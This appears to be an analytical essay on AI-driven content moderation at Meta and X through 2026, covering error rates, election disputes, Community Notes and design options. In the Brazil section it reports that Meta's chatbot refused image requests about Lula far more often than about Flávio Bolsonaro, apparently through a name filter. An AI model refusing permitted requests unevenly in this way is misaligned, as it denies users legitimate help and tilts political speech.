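Firms may still have adopted LLMs more slowly for moderation than for other uses because platforms need each verdict quickly and at low cost. But LLM moderation was spreading by 2026, and Meta's announcement of its new systems emphasised content that nearly everyone wants removed, such as scams and child exploitation. Slow adoption alone does not explain why a firm would start with that content. Fear of political controversy could explain it, but so could poor accuracy on disputed posts or a commitment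 to free speech.

Kokotajlo offered "uncool" as a guess, and the word could describe fear, a change of principle, or fashion. Kokotajlo also said the forecast was "probably just wrong", but was not certain. Some of the predicted censorship would be hard to see from outside, since a feed that steers people away from posting hateful things leaves no deleted posts to count. The forecast's apparent failure is therefore weak evidence that controversy restrained firms.

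### What leaks leave out

Most of the cases above involve one company, and outsiders know about them largely because unhappy employees talked. Relying on leaks can badly distort the picture of why firms drop tools. Suppose a firm drops 100 tools, 80 because they worked poorly and 20 out of political fear. Employees leak half of the cases of fear, because those make them angry, but only one in 40 of the failures. Reporters then hear about ten cases of fear and two of failure, so fear appears to explain 83% of the dropped tools when it actually explains 20%.

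The people who talk to reporters may not know why executives decided as they did. Facebook's spokesman said that the *New York Times*'s sources had no decision-making authority. Zuckerberg decided what to do about Sparing Sharing in a short meeting, and later accounts of it came from people who were briefed on it. Researchers tend to write down their arguments, but executives can give their answers aloud. Staff who know that the policy team will ask about conservatives will also write about conservatives, even when the tool's real problem is its accuracy. None of these reports gives the precision or recall of a tool that Facebook shelved, so readers can't tell whether it would have been worth running.

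Leaks can also make political fear look rarer than it is. Once the chief executive has asked not to see another proposal like Sparing Sharing, an ambitious engineer has good reason to work on something else. No one then tests the idea, writes a memo against it or complains to a reporter about its rejection. If fear stops work that early, it leaves less evidence than a cancelled project does, and a firm where everyone knows what to avoid may have no embarrassing documents to leak.

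## Rolling automation back and then out: Meta in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would switch off part of its automated moderation, giving reasons that could be compared with its later figures. In March 2026, it announced that it would give AI much more of the moderation work. The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the first mostly concerned disputed speech and the second, at least on paper, mostly concerned scams and crime.

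### What Meta switched off

On January 7, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, published *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. In 2016 he had argued against deleting all the pages that Project P found. Meta's software had been scanning posts for violations of every rule. Kaplan wrote that it would now look only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require much higher confidence before its software deleted a post, and stop most demotions of posts that the software only suspected of breaking the rules. Meta had also begun using an LLM to double-check some posts before acting on them.

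Kaplan also estimated an error rate, which firms rarely publish. Meta had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and Kaplan thought that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. By the break-even rule, if one in ten is a mistake, the removals do more good than harm only if a wrongful removal is less than 9 times as bad as a missed violation. If two in ten are mistakes, the limit is 4 times. A firm that considers a wrongful removal 10 times as bad should change its system, most obviously by raising the removal threshold. But the estimate covers all removals together, and Meta published no separate error rate for the less severe violations, which are the ones it stopped looking for.

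In the video accompanying *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) called the change a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Accuracy is a good reason to raise a threshold, but it can't explain why Meta rewrote its rules on the same day. Meta dropped several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, and began replacing its American fact-checkers with crowd-sourced notes. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg gave a political reason for the timing, citing "recent elections" as a catalyst. A few weeks earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Brendan Carr, the incoming chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had written to Meta accusing it of belonging to a "censorship cartel" and warning of a possible government review. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding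 to his threats, he said "Probably", though he had an incentive to claim credit.

Zuckerberg had already defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019, so he may well have believed what he said in 2025. But Meta spent much of the time in between building the systems he was now cutting back. Political pressure probably explains the timing and the new rules, while the error rate could have justified the higher thresholds on its own.

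Free-speech groups mostly approved. The American group FIRE said the changes closely matched its own recommendations, and Inserra (2025) called them praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging caused mistakes. It also pointed to new reports that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules to everyone, not only to "hot-button U.S. political topics".

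Critics objected to the same measure. Mantzarlis (2025), in *Let's fact-check Mark Zuckerberg's fact-checking announcement*, predicted that less scanning would mean more harassment. Index on Censorship's *Will Meta's changes to content moderation work?* (2025) asked whether Meta was after political gain. The conservative site The Patriot Post, in *Meta Must Do More Than Promise Free Speech*, welcomed Meta's promises but wanted proof after what it considered years of censorship.

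### Errors and harassment after the rollback

Meta reported in its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen about 50% from the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases to more sharing of such posts and, for violent content, also to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

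A firm can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, without judging posts any more accurately, so precision, the share of removals that are correct, is the more useful measure. Later in 2025 Meta said more than 90% of its removals on Facebook were correct, and more than 87% on Instagram. Kaplan's estimate in January implied between 80% and 90%. If the figures are comparable, which isn't certain, Meta's judgement improved modestly and much of the drop in mistakes came from removing less.

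Prevalence has a different weakness as a measure of harm. Meta counts only violations of its current rules, so it stopped counting posts that the new rules allowed. Users could have seen much more of what Meta used to ban while the published figure barely changed.

A survey can avoid that problem by asking people what they saw. In June 2025 the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of about 7,000 users in 86 countries. One in six said they had suffered gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. The groups were campaigning against the new rules, the respondents chose to take part, and there was no matching survey from 2024. The results are fair evidence that many people in the groups the old rules protected felt worse off, but they can't be used to measure how much harassment increased.

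According to the available figures, Meta made fewer mistakes, as it had promised, and let somewhat more abuse through, as Mantzarlis had feared, though nobody outside the company can say how much more.

### The return to AI

In March 2026 Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would bring "more advanced AI systems" into enforcement over the next few years, deploying each one after it had consistently outperformed the existing method. Meta said it would keep its Community Standards the same and rely less on outside contractors.

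Meta reported results from several early tests. The new systems stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. One system, tested more widely, cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also said the systems could work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

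Meta reported in this announcement that, in early tests, its AI caught twice as many adult sexual solicitation posts that broke its rules as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. People sometimes repeat the 60% figure as if it applied to all moderation. The improvement is large, but people largely agree about what breaks the rule in this category. Meta did not claim the same for hate speech or political posts, and it published neither the original mistake rate nor the number of posts it tested.

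The rollout went much faster than "the next few years" suggested. The *Financial Times* reported that LLMs were already doing half of the review work by June, and that Meta wanted them to do 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) applied the 90% figure to staff in the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a narrower target in its text, 90% of the review workload for specific formats. A firm could meet that target in a few high-volume categories and still need people for all the difficult cases.

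In spring 2026, however, Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC notes that the cuts affected the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms. Two months earlier, Meta had said it would rely less on contractors and strengthen its internal workforce.

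The employees who complained to the *Guardian* in November said some teams had lost up to two-thirds of their staff. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee repeatedly took a problem to a particular team and found that the team no longer existed. The employees thought the software was weakest in languages other than English, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that it adapts to local slang and culture. A system can process posts in a language without judging them well, and Meta has not published error rates by language.

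### What the 13% average leaves out

Meta responds to these complaints by saying that its AI moderates better than its people. In a statement that Dupré reproduces, the company says the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes "on average" and finds 10% more actual violations.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong, roughly the error rate Meta reports for Facebook. Software that improved on them by Meta's percentages would remove 990 violating posts instead of 900, and 87 innocent ones instead of 100. The wrongful share would fall from 10% to about 8%, which is a worthwhile improvement, but many users would still have innocent posts removed.

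One employee told the *Guardian* that faster systems make mistakes at a greater scale. This could be true even if Meta's figures are correct, because the number of mistakes also depends on how many posts Meta reviews. If Meta used the cheaper software to review twice as many posts of the same kind, it would wrongly remove 174 instead of 100, even though its error rate would be lower.

An average can also hide a worse record on the posts that cause the most trouble. For example, if reviewers made 800 mistakes on scams and sexual solicitation and 200 on political speech, and the AI made 600 and 270, the AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more on political speech. Meta has not published enough to show whether this happened, but it could settle the question by publishing the average broken down by rule and language.

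The comparison with human reviewers leaves out mistakes made by Meta's older software. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had almost a million followers. In March 2026 Meta marked her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not appeal again. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened.

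Meta's spokesman replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper raised. This is a reasonable defence of the new systems, which should reduce such bans by replacing the older tools if they are as good as Meta says. But it does not excuse the appeals process, which failed to correct the older tools' mistakes. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review. Users could easily gain less from a 13% improvement in first decisions than from a working appeal.

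Meta's customer-support AI has also caused problems. In the March announcement, Meta promoted an assistant that could reset passwords and was starting to help people who had lost access to their accounts. According to Constantin, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May.

### Lula's campaign and Brazil's electoral court

The autumn elections tested the new arrangements. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta favoured Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, and the complaint reached the electoral court two weeks before their runoff. Meta missed a deadline (Gazeta de Novo, *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta dar informações sobre igualdade de campanhas*, 2026), and the court fined it R$7.5 million for not complying with a decision (Richter, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, 2026). Most of the dates below come from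 Wallace.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 10 | Lula's campaign complains to the Superior Electoral Court |
| October 15 | The court orders Meta to treat the candidates equally, with a fine of 500,000 reais for each day of noncompliance |
| October 19 | Meta has missed a 72-hour deadline for explaining what it did. The court gives it 24 hours and doubles the daily fine. Meta replies that night |
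| October 21 | Federal prosecutors file a separate suit over blocked and restricted accounts |
| October 25 | Lula wins with 51.8% of valid votes |
| November 10 | The court unanimously fines Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million |

Much of the evidence concerned software other than moderation classifiers. Meta's automatic translation had turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", meaning "future prisoner", into "future president". The Portuguese words for prisoner and president look alike, so this may have been an ordinary machine error, but it turned an attack on one candidate into praise. Users also found that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, would make pictures supporting Flávio but refuse the same request for Lula. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's own data, the refusal rate was 98.1% for Lula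 and 24.7% for Flávio.

Meta told the court that the chatbot would now also reject requests that used only the candidates' first names, according to Pontes (2026), in *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais*. This suggests a possible cause of the disparity. A filter that blocked candidates' usual names would catch nearly every request about Lula, who is known by that one name, but miss requests that said just "Flávio". If that is what happened, a neutral rule produced a fourfold gap, and Meta hadn't tested the filter with the words Brazilians use.

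Another complaint involved posts that supporters published jointly with the official campaign accounts. Meta said that electoral law limits the official accounts, and that Instagram cannot restrict a joint post for one author without restricting it for the other. The supporters therefore lost reach along with the campaign. Such a rule would hurt whichever side published more joint posts more.

Meta also promised that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. According to EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026), the court had required this, and Meta admitted that it had deactivated some of Lula's ads by mistake. Two hours is quick for a Meta appeal and requires having reviewers on duty who know Brazilian politics, so the company had to bring back, for two campaigns, the kind of staff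 it was cutting.

Meta's filing gave no data on how many people each campaign had reached. It relied instead on a remark by the judge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, that the law guarantees equal rules and criteria, not equal results. In principle Meta is right, as the example of Party X and Party Y shows, but a court that accepts the argument needs to see the rules and how the software applied them. Bellizze found that Meta had answered late and incompletely, with some reports in English and others too general to verify.

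The court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for this, charging 500,000 a day for three days and a million a day for six. Bellizze refused to raise the fine to 10 million. He said the record did not support the conclusion that Meta had deliberately tilted the election, which would require robust proof in a separate procedure. He also said that Meta had narrowed the gap in Meta AI's refusals but had not proved identical treatment. The wider case on whether Meta favoured a candidate continues, and the court has set no date for a ruling.

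The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not, and engineers spoke of technical failures. If the report is accurate, it helps both sides, because it shows that the unequal effect was real and that the people closest to it thought it was an accident. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that errors which differed by candidate undermined the technical explanation.

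Meanwhile, Meta was also being criticized for letting too much through. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes how the organization submitted test advertisements containing election disinformation to Facebook before the campaign. Facebook approved eight of them, including four that solely attacked the legitimacy of the vote. It rejected seven, but never explicitly gave disinformation as the reason. Responding to Lula's complaint by making the software more cautious about blocking content would have let more such ads through.

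### No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida

In the same weeks, there were cases in the United States. Instagram suspended the No Kings account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, at the height of the protests against President Trump. After the account reappeared, the organisers still couldn't get into it for several hours. The coalition said people had also reported trouble finding posts about early voting, which the protests were partly meant to encourage.

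On the day itself, Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, blamed heavy posting. The next day he blamed the AI tool, which was based on Anthropic's model Claude. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that the tool was roughly four times as fast as a person browsing. Stone apologised and called the suspension an error.

The first explanation is about writing and the second is about reading. The change may be innocent, since a spokesman answering on a Saturday afternoon will offer the most likely cause before engineers have checked the logs. But nobody outside Meta can check the logs, so a reader who distrusts the company has no more reason to believe the second explanation than the first. In *'No Kings' Means You, Too, Mark Zuckerberg*, Figliuzzi (2026), a retired FBI official, wrote that Zuckerberg's company had "reached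 in" and proved the protesters' point.

Wallace reports that Meta also said its automated systems had wrongly taken down a Florida US Senate candidate's page. Removing a page shortly before voting does harm that a later apology cannot undo, because the campaign will be over. XCheck evidently did not prevent this mistake or the suspension of No Kings.

The Brazilian cases and the No Kings suspension are evidence of how an automated mistake harms a firm during an election when few people are available to correct it. They do not show that LLMs moderate posts badly, because the systems at fault included a translator, an image generator's filter and a detector of suspicious traffic, some of which are older than the 2026 rollout or unrelated to it.

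### Why people suspected bias

Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, told the court that Meta had called everything a mistake but never explained why the mistakes affected only one side. The strength of that argument depends on how many separate mistakes there were.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that Meta is deliberately favouring Flávio, and then hears of ten errors that all hurt Lula. If Meta is innocent and the errors are unrelated, each was equally likely to hurt either man, and the chance that all ten would hurt Lula is about 1 in 1,000. The outsider should now think deliberate bias is about 91% likely. But if a single fault caused all ten errors, they would all hurt Lula half the time even if Meta were innocent, and the outsider's estimate should rise only from 1% to 2%.

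Software repeats its mistakes, so the second calculation will often be closer to the truth. But only Meta knows which errors share a cause. The court let Lula's campaign see much of what Meta had filed, but it protected the company's trade secrets by withholding the technical documents on Meta's algorithms, which could support the innocent explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign also said that Meta had harmed it. That counts against the claim that the mistakes favored one side, though the complaint may have been tactical.

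The result also depends on how likely a person thought intent was to begin with. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, Meta loosened its rules and promised to work with him against foreign censorship. After that, many people would have started well above 1%. Someone who started at 10% would end at 18% even if one fault explained everything. Conservatives reasoned the same way in 2016 and 2020, when they believed Facebook's staff were hostile to them. A firm that moves towards one side gives the other side a reason to see its next accident as intentional.

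Counts of takedowns add to the suspicion. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship with a focus on sexual and reproductive health, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count depends on people reporting their cases to the group, and more will do so as it becomes better known. It may also include accounts that Meta was right to remove. Still, publicity alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in so short a time, and the increase began around the time that Meta expanded its AI enforcement.

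Some Meta employees suggested to the *Guardian* that opaque AI can obscure contentious decisions. They gave no example of a manager using it that way, but the worry is reasonable because honest and dishonest firms would both blame "a technical error." Meta called any claim that it enforces its rules according to politics "baseless" and said that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, but it offered no evidence that an outsider could test.

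### Why Meta took the risk

In 2018 Facebook put more than two dozen experts in a "war room" to protect the elections in Brazil and the United States. In 2026, with both countries voting again, Meta chose to automate more of its moderation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, said in October that relying mainly on automated and crowd-sourced systems in a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition". Changes in accuracy, money and politics since January 2025 had made the risk look more acceptable to Meta.

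Accuracy had improved, though less than Meta's publicity implies. A manager accused of recklessness can defend using an LLM that outperforms a tired reviewer by 13%, but could not defend older software that got one or two of every ten removals wrong. Independent tests also show improvement, but their results are more qualified. On Bluesky, LLMs did much better on already flagged posts than on random ones. Review requests consist largely of flagged and reported posts, so Meta gave the models the work that suits them best.

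Cost probably explains more of the speed than better accuracy does. Better accuracy would justify replacing reviewers one category at a time as test results came in, which is what Meta described in March. Within about two months, it cut a tenth of its workforce across the company, and test results on scams do not explain a cut of that size. The savings are also much larger than the penalties so far. Saving a tenth of Facebook's planned safety budget for 2019, or $370 million, would be more than 280 times the Brazilian fine.

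The January 2025 rollback had also made automation politically safer in the United States. Once Meta stopped searching for insults and falsehoods, its software removed fewer of the posts that Republicans had complained about, and the March announcement concentrated on scams, which are not a partisan issue. But Meta did not spell out that, together, the two decisions may leave LLMs judging disputed posts that its software no longer searches for. Since 2025 it has acted on less severe violations mainly when a user reports them, and an LLM can now review such a report instead of a person. The published figures don't show how many LLM reviews involve disputed speech.

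Meta may have misjudged the politics abroad. Its mistakes in Brazil affected Lula, the sitting president, who then won a fourth term. Civil society groups have since written to him asking his government to regulate how platforms remove posts and suspend accounts. A $1.3 million fine is trivial to a company with $201 billion in annual revenue, but a law written by a president who thinks Meta worked against him could cost far more.

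## Choosing designs that lower the risk

Meta's trouble in Brazil came partly from how much its software could do to an account before a person reviewed the case. A firm can keep the same software but limit it to milder actions, or let users, reviewers or outsiders overrule it. Some of these designs reduce mistakes, while others only change who gets blamed for them.

### How X decides which notes to show

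Community Notes on X, the best-known system of crowd-sourced notes, leaves a misleading post up and adds a short correction underneath. Contributors write the notes and rate each other's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The programme at first showed notes that won a simple majority, but since March 2022 a note has needed approval from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

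Contributors don't declare their politics, so the scoring program infers who disagrees with whom from past ratings. It gives every rater and every note a position on a scale, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula that predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

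Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous that rater usually is, and the two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on the scale. When both are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i(note), measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for politics. X shows a note if i(note) is at least 0.40, f(note) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

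Suppose 40 people rate each of two notes. The first two terms add up to 0.3 for everyone, and left-wing raters are at −1 on the scale and right-wing raters at +1. For Note A, 32 left-wing raters choose "helpful" and 8 right-wing raters choose "not helpful". For Note B, 16 of 20 raters on each side choose "helpful". Both notes have 80% approval, so a majority vote would treat them alike. The formula fits Note A's ratings only if i(note) is 0.2 and f(note) is −0.5, which means politics explains most of the approval. For Note B, i(note) is 0.5 and f(note) is 0.

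The program also lowers the scores of notes that have few ratings, multiplying the score by roughly k/(k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. Note B's score falls to 0.41, barely enough for the note to appear. With only 30 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.38 and stay hidden.

This precaution stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only on the score and found that a third of them would pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

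### What the notes achieve

X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post went up, though some very slow cases raise that average. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that it took a median of six to seven hours for someone to write a note and about as long again for raters to reach a verdict. Even so, research that Laprevotte cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared.

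Community notes do work once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was added and another in which the odds that the author deleted the post doubled. In a third study, 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

Notes lose most of their benefit because they appear late. If 80% of a post's spread has already happened, cutting the rest by 46% prevents about 9% of the total. Of the posts on which someone proposes a note, 91% never display one, so notes would prevent less than 1% of the spread across all posts with a proposed note. That estimate assumes that posts that display notes are of ordinary size, and they are probably larger than average. Still, it is consistent with a finding Laprevotte mentions, that the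 programme's roll-out only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

Notes also fail most often on the subjects that cause platforms the most trouble. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear than others. In 2026 Elon Musk and others amplified a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Fact-checkers quickly disputed it, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none of the notes passed the rating process. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress a helpful note.

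Notes reduce a firm's risk from acting wrongly, because a mistaken note leaves the post up and the author can answer it. They do much less about missed violations. A platform that replaces enforcement against falsehoods with notes leaves most of the falsehoods up without a correction, and it can say that users decided. Notes also don't seem to deter corrected users from posting misleading content again. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 36,077 matched pairs of posts, one with a displayed note and one whose note never appeared, and found no detectable difference in what the authors posted afterwards.

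Meta's version, which replaced its American fact-checkers, has the same weakness in a stronger form. In September 2026 Meta said that it would begin tests in 16 Latin American countries, and that its 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes. That is about one published note for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that volunteers may lose interest if their notes never appear. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, against 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers did. Both can be true if Meta's contributors write about different things from those AFP checks. Mantzarlis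 (2026) also reports, in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, that Meta's notes did appear on politicians' posts in the US midterms.

### Notes that AI writes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour a few months earlier. A new AI writer's latest 50 notes must pass automatic quality checks before raters see its work. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

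X's own team runs the largest system, the Community Writer. It collects posts that users have asked someone to check, including those they asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. One model estimates which posts could get a note. Two versions of Grok then search for evidence and either draft a note or decline to. Other models reject weak drafts, one by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. The system submits the remaining drafts and deletes a note if its early ratings are poor.

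In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. AI accounts for much of the increase, since 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. But in late 2025 X also began using a second scoring model that needs fewer ratings to publish a note, which may explain some of the rise.

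Two studies seem to give opposite results on whether AI notes are better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones over seven months. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and found that X displayed 13% of its notes, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts. The AI notes usually came later, because X gave AI systems a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

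On a scale from 0 to 100, raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones, but raters on the right scored them only about 1 point higher. The programme needs support from both sides, so AI notes that appeal to only one don't help it.

AI writing adds a political risk that the original design lacked. X can truthfully say that users decide which notes appear, but its own software now writes more than half of them. DiResta, who supports the programme, found that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate it. The Community Writer also skips posts that seem unlikely to earn a note, so it will tend to avoid claims that divide raters. To answer suspicions of favouritism, Miller and colleagues publish the writer's code and prompts, which at least lets critics look for bias, and hold it to the same rules as outside writers.

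### Labels, warnings and reduced reach

A platform that writes its own labels doesn't have to wait for raters. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, willingness to share still fell by more than 16%. These results come from answers in a study, and people scrolling through a feed may pay less attention to labels.

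The threshold formula shows when a label is worth using. Suppose a label prevents a share s of the harm that a violation does, and a mistaken label costs a share w of what a wrongful removal costs. Labelling beats leaving the post alone when

p > wCw / (wCw + sCm).

Suppose a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and s is 0.25, the reduction in sharing from the experiment. If a mistaken label is a tenth as bad as a wrongful removal, the firm should label posts whose probability of being a violation is above about 0.62 and remove those above about 0.83. If a mistaken label is 0.3 times as bad, labels are not worth using at any probability, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. An action milder than removal is useful only if it reduces the harm from mistakes by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit.

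Reducing a post's reach can prevent more harm than labeling it, because fewer people see it. Authors who don't know about it can't complain, but that secrecy is also why people call it hidden censorship. Twitter said in 2018 that it did not "shadow ban", which it defined as making someone's posts invisible to everyone else. In December 2022, after Musk bought the company, reporters with access to its records described internal tools that kept particular accounts out of trends and search results. Twitter could defend its earlier statement under its own definition, but many conservatives felt that it had lied to them.

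Platforms can fairly reply that every ranked feed gives some posts less reach than others and that nobody is owed a place in it. The complaint is stronger when the platform has judged a particular post close to breaking a rule and doesn't tell its author, who then has nothing to appeal. In 2023 X began visibly labeling some posts whose reach it had limited. Such notices bring more complaints at the time but prevent a later scandal about secrecy, and EU law requires them anyway.

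Warnings before posting have the smallest effects, but mistaken ones do almost no harm because the user can ignore them. In a randomised test that Twitter published in 2022, users prompted to reconsider drafts that looked offensive posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt. Glauser also reports that advertisements asking people to think about accuracy before sharing reduced further sharing of misinformation among users who had shared it before, by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. The advertisements don't judge anyone's post, so neither party has much to object to.

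### Filters that users choose

Another option is to let users decide what to filter out. In 2020 a Stanford group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", which would give users a choice of filters from outside suppliers. Bluesky has built something similar. Anyone can run a service that labels posts as rude, sexual, misleading or anything else, and subscribers can hide the labelled posts, see a warning first or ignore the label. Bluesky's own moderators still remove illegal material, and users of its app can't unsubscribe from the company's own labels.

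When users choose their own filters, a wrong label hides a post only from the readers who turned that filter on. The revenue risk is lower too. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic posts cut the number of ads people saw on Facebook by 27%, so if a tenth of users turned on a similar filter, and they were typical users, the total number of ads seen would fall by less than 3%. But a filter can hide only the violations that have been labeled. At the recall that Singh and colleagues estimated for Bluesky's system, a user who hides everything it labels would still see more than three-quarters of the violations.

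Letting users choose their own filters makes moderation somewhat less politically contentious, because a person who dislikes swearing and a person who enjoys it no longer need the same rule. But these filters don't protect people outside the conversation. If someone posts a woman's home address with a call to visit her, she can filter the post out of her own feed while her attackers still read it. Defamation, blackmail and incitement are similar, because the harm comes from other people seeing the post.

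Many Bluesky users also want more than control over their own feeds. In December 2024 the journalist Jesse Singal, whose writing on transgender issues many users objected to, joined the platform. Users could block the journalist themselves, but more than 20,000 people signed a petition asking the company to ban Singal. Governments can also use the design. In April 2025 Bluesky hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the authorities' request, using a label that its own app always applied there. People could still see the accounts through other apps, which is more than most platforms would have allowed, but the company was criticised for doing a government's work.

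The firm also has to choose the default settings, which most people never change. It will get complaints from people who lose readers if the default is strict, and from people who see abuse if it is loose. User filters therefore work best for matters of taste.

### Cross-check, the shield that became a scandal

None of these designs helps much when the software acts against a famous account. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that Facebook built its cross-check programme, or XCheck, to prevent mistakes in such cases. If the ordinary system decided that a post by a listed account broke a rule, the post stayed up until other reviewers had checked it. The worry about mistakes was reasonable. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, noted that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement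 attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would produce a million daily mistakes.

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked documents about the programme, which had grown to 5.8 million users by 2020, about 0.2% of Facebook users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook program gives VIPs immunity from standard moderation* (2021), the documents gave avoiding "PR fires" as the reason for the programme. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Lets ‘Whitelist’ VIPs Break All of Its Posting Rules, Report Says* adds that reviewers never looked at most of the posts. The second check was therefore in practice an exemption for many accounts. NDTV reported that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the programme "an attempted safeguard against mistakes". In October 2021 the Board rebuked Facebook for failing to tell it about the programme, according to *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over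 VIP program* (Hou, 2021).

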